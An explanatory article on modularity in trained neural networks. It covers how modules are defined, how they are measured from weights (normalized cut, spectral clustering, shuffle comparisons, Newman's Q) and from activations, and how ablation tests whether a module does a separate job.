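# Modularity in trained neural networks: how it is measured and how training can induce it

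## What is a module in a neural network, and why want one?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into parts that interact weakly and do different jobs. A module is one of those parts, a group of neurons, weights or directions in the network's internal activity that a researcher treats as a unit. Engineers deliberately build most complicated machines out of modules, but nobody lays out the inside of a trained network that way, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the network has modules and whether a change in training can produce them.

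### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron here is a small calculation. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the data (the brightness of each pixel, say), the output layer holds the answer, and the layers between them are hidden. A network with one hidden layer of H neurons computes

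y = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Hφ(w_H·x + b_H),

where x is the input, φ is the nonlinear function, and neuron j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weight v_j. Deeper networks repeat the step, and in recurrent networks the neurons also feed one another over several time steps. The H activations of a layer together make a point in an H-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, which is why a module need not be a set of whole neurons.

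The training loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower it. Often the designer adds a second term, a regularizer, which favors some property of the weights:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × regularizer.

The constant λ sets how much the property matters relative to accuracy. The two most common regularizers are the sum of the absolute weights (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2), and both push weights toward zero.

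### Weak connection, different function, clean removal

A network has structural modularity when connections are strong inside groups of neurons and weak between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) use a definition of this kind in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* and stress that it refers only to the learned weights, not to the data or the activations. They measure modularity with the normalized cut, or n-cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group.

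Functional specialization means that different parts of the network are necessary for different tasks or inputs. Researchers can't determine this from the weights alone. They have to run the network, and they usually use ablation, which means disabling a part to see what stops working. Clean removal is a stricter criterion, which requires that deleting a module destroys its function and leaves every other function near its former level.

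A network's structural modules can differ greatly from its functional ones. Suppose a small network receives an image of two handwritten digits side by side and has to name both. Its hidden neurons form two groups of twenty.

In one version, each group receives the whole image and learns to name both digits. No connections run between the groups, and the final answer is the average of their outputs. The structure is as modular as it could be, but the groups do the same job, and deleting either one leaves the other still able to name both digits.

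In another version, the left group sees only the left digit and the right group only the right digit, but heavy connections link every neuron in each group to every neuron in the other. The neurons in each group come in pairs with equal activations a, and the two members of a pair send weights +w and −w to each neuron in the other group, so their contributions wa and −wa cancel. The network looks like one densely connected group if you consider only the sizes of the weights, but ablating the left group makes it lose the left digit without affecting the right one. This arrangement is contrived, but it shows that counting connections can miss a perfect division of labor.

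Trained networks can also have structure without specialization. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a recurrent network from two groups of 25 neurons, each receiving its own digit as input. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. This task should suit specialized groups well, since each group can classify its own digit and needs only one bit from the other group, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

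Béna and Goodman set the fraction p of possible connections between the groups that were present. They measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, which in this network equals (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)) and runs from 0 for full connection to ½ for none. Even above Q = 0.4, a level they describe as very modular, the groups specialized only weakly. This is less surprising given how many connections can remain at that level. Q passes 0.4 once p falls below about 0.11, which still leaves up to 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, and the task requires the groups to share only one bit. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This was a toy network, and other architectures behave differently, but it was so well suited to specialization that it is a reasonable place to test whether structural modularity is enough to produce it. Béna and Goodman also point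 to earlier studies in which specialization emerged without modular structure, and they concede that by testing only their two built-in groups they could miss specialists scattered across both.

A group may not be cleanly removable even when the other two properties hold. In the ideal solution to the odd-or-even task, each group recognizes its own digit and sends a single bit to the other, so the groups are almost unconnected and have different jobs. But if the left group is deleted, the right group no longer receives the bit that determines which digit to return. The network as a whole therefore fails, although the right group can still recognize its own digit.

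In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a network to add numbers modulo 59 while penalizing long connections. The trained network had three parallel modules, visible in a drawing of its weights. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the modules working together in something like a majority vote, so that no module performs a separable part of the task.

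### Why an ordinary loss has no preference for modules

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its hidden neurons, and the order of a sum does not matter. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, so a neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary. Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing* that a layer of H neurons has H! orderings that all give the same input-output behavior. For 25 neurons, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orderings.

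Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry explains why brains are so modular and artificial networks are not. In a brain, a connection between distant neurons requires energy, volume and time, so it is more efficient to keep neurons that communicate close together. In an ordinary artificial network, distance between neurons isn't defined. Swapping neurons changes neither the training loss nor the popular regularizers.

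The conjecture needs qualifying, because permutation symmetry does not by itself prevent modularity. Relabeling the neurons of a modular network leaves it just as modular, so a regularizer can respect the symmetry and still favor modules. The penalty that Filan and colleagues designed to promote clusterability does this. The symmetry does rule out a penalty that depends on a neuron's position. More generally, an ordinary loss does not penalize connections between groups of neurons.

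Removing all the cancelling connections from the second two-digit network does not change its outputs, so the prediction loss is the same with or without them. Such ties are common because, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains, many different weight settings can produce the same function in a network with more parameters than its task requires. An L1 or L2 regularizer would break this particular tie, since it penalizes the cancelling weights even though together they have no effect on the outputs. But the penalty depends only on a weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 adds the same penalty whether it is within a group or between groups.

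Ordinary training may still produce modules if the data favor them, even when the loss has no term for them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models use largely distinct neurons for language and for several kinds of reasoning, although the loss does not penalize the number of active neurons.

### Where the idea comes from, and what people hope to gain

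People hoped to understand complex systems part by part long before current neural networks existed. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. After a few hours, the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is uniform throughout the building. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently over short periods. Over long periods it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one temperature reading per room is enough to describe how the rooms affect each other.

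Simon concluded that people can describe nearly decomposable systems because they can ignore most of the detailed interactions between parts, and that complex systems without this structure might largely escape observation and understanding. Filan and colleagues study clusterability for the same reason. In a clusterable network, an analyst could examine what each module does and combine the results into an account of the whole network.

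However, Simon's theorem does not fully apply to neural networks. Heat flows in proportion to a coefficient, so a weak link has little effect over any short period, but in the odd-or-even network one thin connection can determine the entire answer.

Simon also argued that such systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers, each building watches of about 1,000 parts. One has to start over after every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten and loses only a little work each time. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The parable suits evolution, where stable intermediate forms survive and become building blocks. It applies less well to the usual training of a neural network, which adjusts all the weights of a complete network together instead of assembling it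 piece by piece.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception and language depend on mental modules, while general reasoning does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he used to characterize a module and treats one of them, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. In the classic example, a visual illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

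Another of Fodor's marks of a module is that it breaks down in a characteristic way. Some brain lesions, for example, take away face recognition and leave other abilities intact. Anyone who wants to delete a hazardous skill from a trained model and keep the rest is hoping for a similarly selective effect. Fodor's criteria mostly concern what a system does and what information it can use, while Simon's concern how strongly parts interact. Some of the confusion over modules in neural networks comes from switching between these two sets of criteria without saying so.

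Around 1991, work on neural networks added another reason to want modules, which was to reduce interference between subtasks. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, observed that a single network trained to perform different subtasks on different occasions generally learns slowly and generalizes poorly, because the subtasks disturb one another's weights. Their remedy was a design that Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) had introduced in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Each input goes to several separate networks, called experts, and a gating network (an early router) assigns the experts shares g₁, g₂, … that sum to one. The system's output is g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + …, where y₁, y₂, … are the experts' outputs. Training corrects each expert in proportion to the estimated probability that it produced the right answer. An expert that starts out slightly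 better on some kind of input therefore gets most of the practice on it and improves further.

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, tested the design on a simulated retina that showed one of nine objects in one of nine places. The system had to report sometimes what the object was and sometimes where it was. In every run, an expert with hidden neurons took over the "what" task, and the expert without any took over the "where" task, which is simple enough for a single layer. The system learned this division of labor, but its designers had built the three networks as separate units and gave the gating network the name of the current task.

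Nowlan and Hinton tested a mixture of experts on recognizing vowels from two sound frequencies. On speakers outside the training data, it misclassified 15.1% of the vowels, compared with 23.3% for a single network. Overfitting does not explain the gap, since the single networks did worse on their training data than the mixtures did on new speakers. But the problem is small, and because the experts were built as separate networks, their better result is only weak evidence about modules inside one densely connected network.

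The last hoped-for benefit is reuse in related tasks, which *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, a study of recurrent networks, suggests could be possible with specialized modules. Designers could also protect these modules from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned from an old one.

The main reason for doubt is that sharing computation saves work. Liu and colleagues trained a network to produce three outputs, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². These require only three different squares, and the trained network had exactly three active neurons for them in one layer. If each output had a separate module that shared nothing with the others, the modules would have to compute six squares in total. Jacobs and Jordan described the general trade-off in their paper arguing for experts. They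 wrote that methods that fit one function to the whole range of inputs need less storage than methods that fit it region by region, and may generalize better.

A network may not develop modules even when its task splits neatly into parts. The recurrent-network study used a memory task with two independent channels, and without an added constraint its networks still developed mixed selectivity, meaning that single neurons responded to both channels. Networks can also make do with fewer neurons through superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Modularity may therefore reduce accuracy or require a larger network.

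When someone calls a network modular, three things need to be checked separately: whether its parts are weakly connected, whether they do different jobs, and whether one can be removed without harming the network's other abilities. The weights are enough to check the first, but the second takes experiments on the running network. Checking the third means deleting the part and then testing everything else the network could do.

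## How is modularity measured from a network's weights?

Filan and colleagues measure structural modularity by representing the trained network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted edges. They then look for a way to divide the graph into groups with little edge weight between them.

### Turning a network into a graph

In the graph of a fully connected network, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection between them, so connections of −0.9 and +0.9 give the same edge weight. Edges have no direction, and the graph omits biases. Pruning, which sets weights to zero (usually the smallest ones), can remove all of a neuron's connections, and Filan and colleagues leave such neurons out of the graph.

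In convolutional networks, a common design for images, each node is a whole channel, which is the output of one small filter as it slides across the image. If a 3 × 3 block of weights links a channel to one in the next layer, the weight of the edge between them is the sum of the nine absolute values. Many of these networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each channel by a running estimate of its spread and a learned factor. Filan and colleagues multiply this rescaling into the edge weights. They omit the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

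### The normalized cut

Write A_ij for the weight of the edge between neurons i and j, with A_ij = 0 if there is no edge. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges,

d_i = A_i1 + A_i2 + … + A_iN,

where N is the number of neurons. The volume of a group X, written vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. An edge inside the group counts twice toward the volume, once from each end. Let cut(X) be the total weight of the edges that run from X to the rest of the network. For a division into k groups X₁, …, X_k, the normalized cut is then

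n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + cut(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + cut(X_k)/vol(X_k).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and a lower total means a more clusterable network. Some texts, including *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), multiply this total by ½, so values from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

The n-cut divides by volume because minimizing the cut alone often just separates a single node from the rest, as von Luxburg explains. In the n-cut, a group of one neuron contributes 1, the maximum for any group, because all of its weight connects to neurons outside the group.

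A network with four neurons is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂. The connections x₁–h₁ and x₂–h₂ have weight 0.9, and the other two, x₁–h₂ and x₂–h₁, have weight 0.1. Call this the paired network. Every neuron has degree 1, so the groups {x₁, h₁} and {x₂, h₂} each have volume 2. The edges between the groups carry 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives

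n-cut = 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

If the same four weights are rearranged into a hub network, where both 0.9s leave x₁ and both 0.1s leave x₂, then x₁ has degree 1.8, x₂ has degree 0.2, and the hidden neurons still have degree 1. The old grouping now cuts a weight of 1.0, and its n-cut rises to 1.0/2.8 + 1.0/1.2 ≈ 1.19. The best of the seven possible two-way divisions puts x₂ in a group by itself and scores 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8 ≈ 1.05. So the n-cut depends on how the weights are arranged, even when their sizes stay the same. The normalization was meant to discourage single-node splits like this one, but the other six divisions score worse.

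Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives a probability. If we pick a group at random, and then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons with probability proportional to its weight, this is the chance that the connection leads out of the group. Connections inside the group count twice, because both their ends are there. For the paired network, the probability is 0.2/2, or 10%. Every group is equally likely to be picked, so a group of three neurons affects the result as much as a group of three hundred.

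Filan and colleagues mostly divide each network into 12 groups. Their fully connected networks have four hidden layers of 256 neurons and, before training, n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's weight that leads out of it, which is about 85%. If the weight were spread evenly over 12 equal groups, the share would be 11/12, or about 92%. An untrained network is therefore close to having no group structure, and the search for a good division finds only a little.

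### Finding the groups

The four-neuron network has only seven two-way divisions to check. A network for 28 × 28 images with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 1,800 nodes, and finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Filan and colleagues use an approximation called normalized spectral clustering, which works as follows:

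1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the graph Laplacian L = D − A.
2. Find the vectors u, with one entry per neuron, that satisfy Lu = λDu for some number λ. These are the (generalized) eigenvectors and the λs are their eigenvalues. Keep the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Describe each neuron by k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
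4. Sort the resulting points into k clusters with k-means, a procedure that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centers and moving each center to the average of its points.
5. Take these clusters as the groups and compute their n-cut.

The reason this works is easiest to see from a formula for the eigenvalue. For any eigenvector u,

λ = [sum over all edges of A_ij(u_i − u_j)²] / [sum over all neurons of d_i u_i²].

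When λ is small, strongly connected neurons must have nearly equal entries in its eigenvector, so neurons in the same tightly connected group end up close together in step 3. If the graph consists of separate pieces, von Luxburg shows that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. The paired network has eigenvalues 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same entry for every neuron, so it doesn't distinguish the groups. The eigenvector for 0.2 has the entry +1 for x₁ and h₁ and −1 for x₂ and h₂, so k-means easily separates the two pairs.

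In larger networks the entries rarely line up so neatly. The exact problem requires each entry to be one of a few values that stand for group membership. Spectral clustering drops this restriction, which makes the problem easy to solve but doesn't guarantee that its groups are close to the best ones. Von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs that a cut across the middle would divide evenly, through only two edges. A closely related version of the algorithm always cuts these ladders lengthwise, through many more edges. The n-cut the algorithm reports is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and a high value could mean either that the network has no good division or that the algorithm missed one.

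### Comparison with shuffled networks

A raw n-cut is hard to interpret, because any unevenness in the weights makes a network easier to divide. If a few weights are large and the rest are near zero, some division will keep most of the large ones inside groups, even if training put them in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with 50 shuffled copies. They make each copy by randomly permuting the entries of each layer's weight matrix, then run the same clustering on it. For convolutional networks, they shuffle the edges between channels after building the graph. The shuffled networks have the same weights in each layer as the trained one, so a lower n-cut in the trained network must come from how its weights are arranged.

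They summarize the comparison with two numbers. The p-value estimates how often a shuffled network would have an n-cut at least as low as the trained one. With 50 shuffles its smallest possible value is 1/51, just under 0.02, which it reaches when the trained network beats every shuffle. The Z-score is

Z = (n-cut of the trained network − mean n-cut of the shuffles) / standard deviation of the shuffles,

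and negative values mean that the trained network is more clusterable than its shuffles.

Filan and colleagues say that a network's absolute clusterability increases when its n-cut decreases, and they use relative clusterability for the comparison with its shuffles. A network can have high absolute clusterability without being much more clusterable than its shuffles. Inception-V3, an image classifier designed with parallel branches, has an n-cut of only 2.91, but its shuffles average 2.94. Most of its absolute clusterability therefore comes from features that survive the shuffling, and Filan and colleagues suggest that the likely source is its modular architecture. Some training methods also make a network more clusterable than it was before training but less clusterable than its own shuffles.

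The four-neuron example shows how much a p-value depends on network size. The network's weights can take six distinct arrangements. Two pair each input with its own hidden neuron and have an n-cut of 0.2. In the other four, the strong weights share a neuron and the n-cut is about 1.05. A third of all shuffles therefore tie with the paired network, so its p-value can't fall much below 0.33, even though 90% of each group's weight stays inside the group.

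In large networks, by contrast, the n-cuts of the shuffles barely vary, so a network can be significantly more clusterable than its shuffles while remaining far from separable. Filan and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, without pruning or any regularizer. All five were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles, but their average n-cut was 10.02, against 10.17 for the shuffles. About 84% of a typical group's weight left the group, compared with 85% in the shuffles. The gap was much larger in pruned networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Their average n-cut was 8.35, roughly 23 standard deviations below their shuffles, but about 70% of a typical group's weight still left the group.

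A second kind of shuffle, used on pruned networks, permutes only the nonzero weights, so the pattern of surviving connections stays the same. Networks shuffled this way were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, and the trained networks were more clusterable still, so both the pattern of connections and the placement of large weights within it contribute to clusterability.

### Newman's modularity score

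Researchers who study social and biological networks more often use the score Q, the same one that Béna and Goodman used for their two-group recurrent network. In place of a separate comparison with shuffles, Q has a correction for chance inside the formula. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues that a good division has fewer edges between groups than expected, and that a small number of such edges is not enough. If m is the total weight of all edges, then

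Q = sum over groups of [(weight inside the group)/m − (vol(group)/2m)²].

The first term is the share of all weight that lies inside the group. The second is the share that would lie there on average if edges formed at random while neurons kept their degrees. In the paired network m = 2, so each group contributes 0.9/2 − (2/4)² = 0.2, and Q = 0.4. Béna and Goodman describe this level as very modular.

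When all k groups have the same volume, Q equals 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, so for a fixed number of groups, a lower n-cut means a higher Q. With 12 such groups, an n-cut of 8.35 corresponds to a Q of only about 0.22, and the n-cuts of untrained networks correspond to about 0.06.

The main difference between the two scores is that the researcher has to choose the number of groups for the n-cut, while Newman's algorithm for maximizing Q finds the number itself. In the hub network, every division into two groups has a negative Q and leaving the network whole gives Q = 0, so Newman's algorithm would leave it undivided, whereas spectral clustering with k = 2 has to return two groups. Newman's algorithm splits a network according to the signs of the entries in one eigenvector, then tries to split each part again, and stops when no further split would raise Q. The eigenvector comes from a matrix with entries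 A_ij − d_i d_j/2m. Newman writes in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* that this matrix plays a role similar to that of the graph Laplacian in methods that minimize cuts.

Q's model of chance doesn't fit layered networks very well. It expects a weight of 0.25 between x₁ and x₂ in the paired network, although two inputs can never connect. Shuffling within layers avoids this mistake but doesn't preserve the neurons' degrees, so a network in which a few neurons have most of the weight can differ from its shuffles for reasons that have little to do with groups. For example, the hub network's n-cut of 1.05 is above the average of its shuffles, about 0.77, only because x₁ has both strong connections.

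### Where the n-cut can mislead

The choice of k matters a good deal. Filan and colleagues repeated their measurements on pruned MNIST networks with several values of k, and the table gives the results for networks trained without dropout. The rows for 2 to 10 groups use 320 shuffles per network, and the row for 12 groups comes from their main experiment, which used 50.

| Groups | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving a typical group, trained | Networks more clusterable than all their shuffles |
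|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 17% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 65% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 71% | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 74% | 5 of 5 |

With two groups, only 17% of the weight crosses the boundary, yet no network was significantly clusterable. This is probably because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling leaves the total weight of each layer unchanged, so this split has the same n-cut in a trained network and in its shuffles. It also isn't the kind of modularity researchers are looking for, since every input has to pass through both halves. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of groups that is neither too small nor comparable to the number of neurons. The table supports this for 4 to 12 groups, but it also shows that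 n-cuts for different numbers of groups can't be compared directly.

Tiny groups can also distort the score. A group with no connections to the rest of the network adds nothing to the n-cut. If a few small clumps of neurons become detached, the algorithm can therefore return each clump as a group, put everything else in one large group, and report an n-cut near zero, even if the large group has no internal divisions. This occasionally happened to Filan and colleagues in networks trained with an L2 regularizer. They judged that the low scores did not reflect the bulk of the network and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. That was sensible, but their averages for L2 training therefore leave out these networks. Reporting group sizes along with the n-cut would make such cases easy to spot.

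Networks that compute the same function can also have different n-cuts. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, changes the graph but not what the network computes. If h₂ in the paired network is a ReLU neuron, dividing its incoming weights by 9 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 9 raises the n-cut of these four neurons from 0.2 to about 0.42. When Filan and colleagues train networks to be clusterable, they rescale each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and bias have a fixed overall size. Otherwise, training could lower the n-cut just by rescaling. Their basic definition of the n-cut does not correct for rescaling, apart from the adjustment for batch normalization.

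Finally, the weight graph contains no information about the data. In MNIST, corner pixels are almost always black, so a large weight from one has practically no effect on the network, but it counts in full toward the n-cut. The graph also discards the signs of the weights, so clustering it would merge the two groups in the earlier example of a two-digit network with cancelling connections. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) lists structural separation and functional specialization as two components of modularity. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate statistical test for each.

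### Grouping neurons by their activations

One alternative is to run the network on data and group the neurons that behave alike. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden neuron by its correlation with every input and every output. For digit images of 14 × 14 pixels and ten possible answers, that makes a list of 206 numbers per neuron. Neurons whose lists are exact opposites count as having the same role. The method starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. This produces a tree with a grouping for every possible number of clusters, so the number doesn't have to be chosen in advance. In the digit network, one cluster responded to a region shaped like a 0 and correlated most strongly with the output for "0". The method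 uses neither a graph between neurons nor n-cut. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which merging criterion best describes a network.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) also apply spectral clustering to a graph of neurons, but they compute the edge weights from activations. They record each neuron's activation, before the ReLU, on a set of validation images. The weight of the edge between two neurons is the square of their Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the two neurons' activations across the images and so detects any relationship in which one activation consistently rises or consistently falls as the other rises. Neurons in distant layers, or in the same layer, can share an edge, which makes this graph much denser than the weight graph.

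In the previous section's two-digit network with cancelling connections, the left group's activations depend only on the left digit and the right group's only on the right digit. If the digits are independent, activations in different groups are uncorrelated, so the activation graph separates the groups that the weight graph merged. In the network with two unconnected groups that each classify both digits, neurons in different groups would often correlate because they respond to the same digit, so the activation graph might well link neurons that have no connection. The activation graph measures how similarly neurons respond, which is closer to function than to structure.

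The correlation graph also depends on the choice of images. If the two digits in each image always matched, neurons for the left digit would correlate with neurons for the right one even if they shared no computation, and the graph could merge two groups that work independently.

Hod and colleagues applied several tests of function to the groups from the weight graph and the activation graph and found no clear overall difference. This surprised them, since the weight graph uses no information from the running network. In at least one exception, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small color photographs), it was noticeably easier to find a single image that strongly activated a whole group when the groups came from the activation graph.

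## How can one test that a module does a separate job?

Researchers cluster a network's weights or activations to find candidate modules, then ablate each one to see which tasks depend on it. How much an ablation proves depends on what replaces the missing activations and what the researchers compare the drop in performance with.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Later layers still receive a number from an ablated neuron, so the researcher has to choose that number. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on some other input. Two less common choices are the value the neuron takes most often (*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, 2024) and a constant found by optimization (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024).

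Zero ablation can make an unimportant neuron look important. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every input. It carries almost no information, but the next layer has learned biases that allow for it. Setting the activation to zero shifts every sum the neuron contributes to, and accuracy may collapse as a result. Mean ablation avoids this by leaving the activation at about 5. In a transformer, all components read from and write to one shared stream of activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore push later, relevant ones outside their usual range. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also warns about using zero ablation on any network trained without randomly skipped layers.

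Mean ablation can also create activations that never occurred in training. If a neuron is +1 for odd digits and −1 for even ones, its mean is about 0, a value it never takes. Resampling always gives +1 or −1, but that value is wrong for the current input about half the time, so later layers receive false information instead of none. Resampling a group of neurons can also give them values that conflict with the rest of their layer, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

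Both methods remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. This lets researchers study one specific language task while leaving general grammar processing intact, but it can also hide what a module does. If the left digit is a 3 in every reference image, mean ablation leaves the left group with roughly its usual activations for a 3, so the network still recognizes 3s.

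Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite correct answers. For a given neuron, m is the midpoint of its activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. They write any replacement value as

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where the dose λ is 1 in the intact network, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the neuron has its activation from the other prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on a true statement and 6 on a false one. Setting it to zero amounts to a dose of 2 on the true statement and −2 on the false one. Zero ablation therefore doubles the signal in one case and reverses and doubles it in the other, when the purpose was to remove it.

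### Why a small drop can mislead

A module may matter even if ablating it barely lowers accuracy. The earlier two-digit network in which each group identifies both digits still works if one group is ablated, but not if both are.

Other parts of a network may also compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* describes later layers of language models doing this. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backups, which they call counterweights, are already active in the intact network, where they work against the signal from another component. For example, suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the model's margin for the right answer, and a counterweight that responds to the core subtracts 2, leaving a margin of 3. Removing the core's signal also removes the opposition to it, so the margin falls by only 3, although the core was contributing 5.

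To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the dose λ on these neurons and measured how much neurons and other directions further along contributed. A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the dose passed some level, then start to rise. They found nearly straight lines instead:

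contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at half doses fairly well. The experiment covers one narrow task, and the researchers picked directions whose output weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. But where they exist, the drop after an ablation understates what the missing part was contributing.

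### Specificity and double dissociation

A large drop isn't conclusive either, because deleting enough neurons harms almost any network. The researcher has to compare the damage across tasks. Write drop(M, T) for the accuracy on task T in the intact network minus the accuracy after ablating module M. If M is the module for task A, its ablation specificity is

drop(M, A) − average of drop(M, B) over all other tasks B.

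A double dissociation requires high specificity in both directions. Ablating module A must harm task A but spare task B, and ablating module B must do the reverse. The table uses invented accuracies to show three possible outcomes for a network that names two digits. The intact network scores 97% on each digit, and guessing would score 10%.

| Outcome | Ablated group | Left-digit accuracy | Right-digit accuracy | Specificity (points) |
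|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | Left | 12% | 95% | 83 |
| | Right | 94% | 11% | 83 |
| One-sided failure | Left | 30% | 95% | 65 |
| | Right | 34% | 94% | −60 |
| General damage | Left | 35% | 38% | 3 |
| | Right | 33% | 36% | −3 |

In the one-sided case, ablating the right group does almost the same damage as ablating the left, perhaps because the left digits are blurrier and the network needs all its neurons to read them. A researcher who ablated only the left group would find a specificity of 65 points and might mistakenly conclude that this group handles the left digit.

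Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, guard against this mistake by keeping the task fixed and changing what they ablate. Their specificity gap is the drop in performance on task A from ablating A's own module, minus the average drop on A from ablating the modules for other tasks. In the one-sided example, the gap for the left digit is only 67 − 63 = 4 points. They also ablate random sets of parts, matched to the module in number and type, to measure how much damage comes just from losing capacity. In language models, ablating the whole attention heads and MLP blocks (a transformer's main building blocks) they had identified for a task usually did more damage than ablating random ones, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how they selected the parts. For sets of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

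### Testing clusters for importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues compared the groups of neurons they found by spectral clustering with random groups. They used image classifiers, from small ones for MNIST to large ones for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet, and split every cluster by layer. They then compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

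A piece is important if setting all weights into and out of it to zero lowers accuracy. It is coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input. Hod and colleagues measured coherence in several ways. One was the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drop for any class, which should be large if the piece matters for only some classes. Another was how strongly the piece responded to an image optimized to excite the whole piece as much as possible.

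To judge how often clusters beat their controls, they ranked each piece against its 19 random sets and converted the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, which is low when the piece beats most of its controls. They then averaged −log p over the network. This average would be about 0.98 if clusters were no better than random sets. For importance, the average was higher than that in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, ranging from 1.10 to 2.54.

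The average can be high without most clusters beating their controls, because a cluster that beats all 19 adds about 3.69 to the sum and one that loses to all 19 adds about 0.03. A network with equal numbers of each would average 1.86. Hod and colleagues therefore also computed 2x/(x + μ) for each cluster, where x is its own score and μ is the average score of its controls. For importance, the average of this measure was above 1 in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Clustering finds some unusually important groups, but the average group is often less important than a random one.

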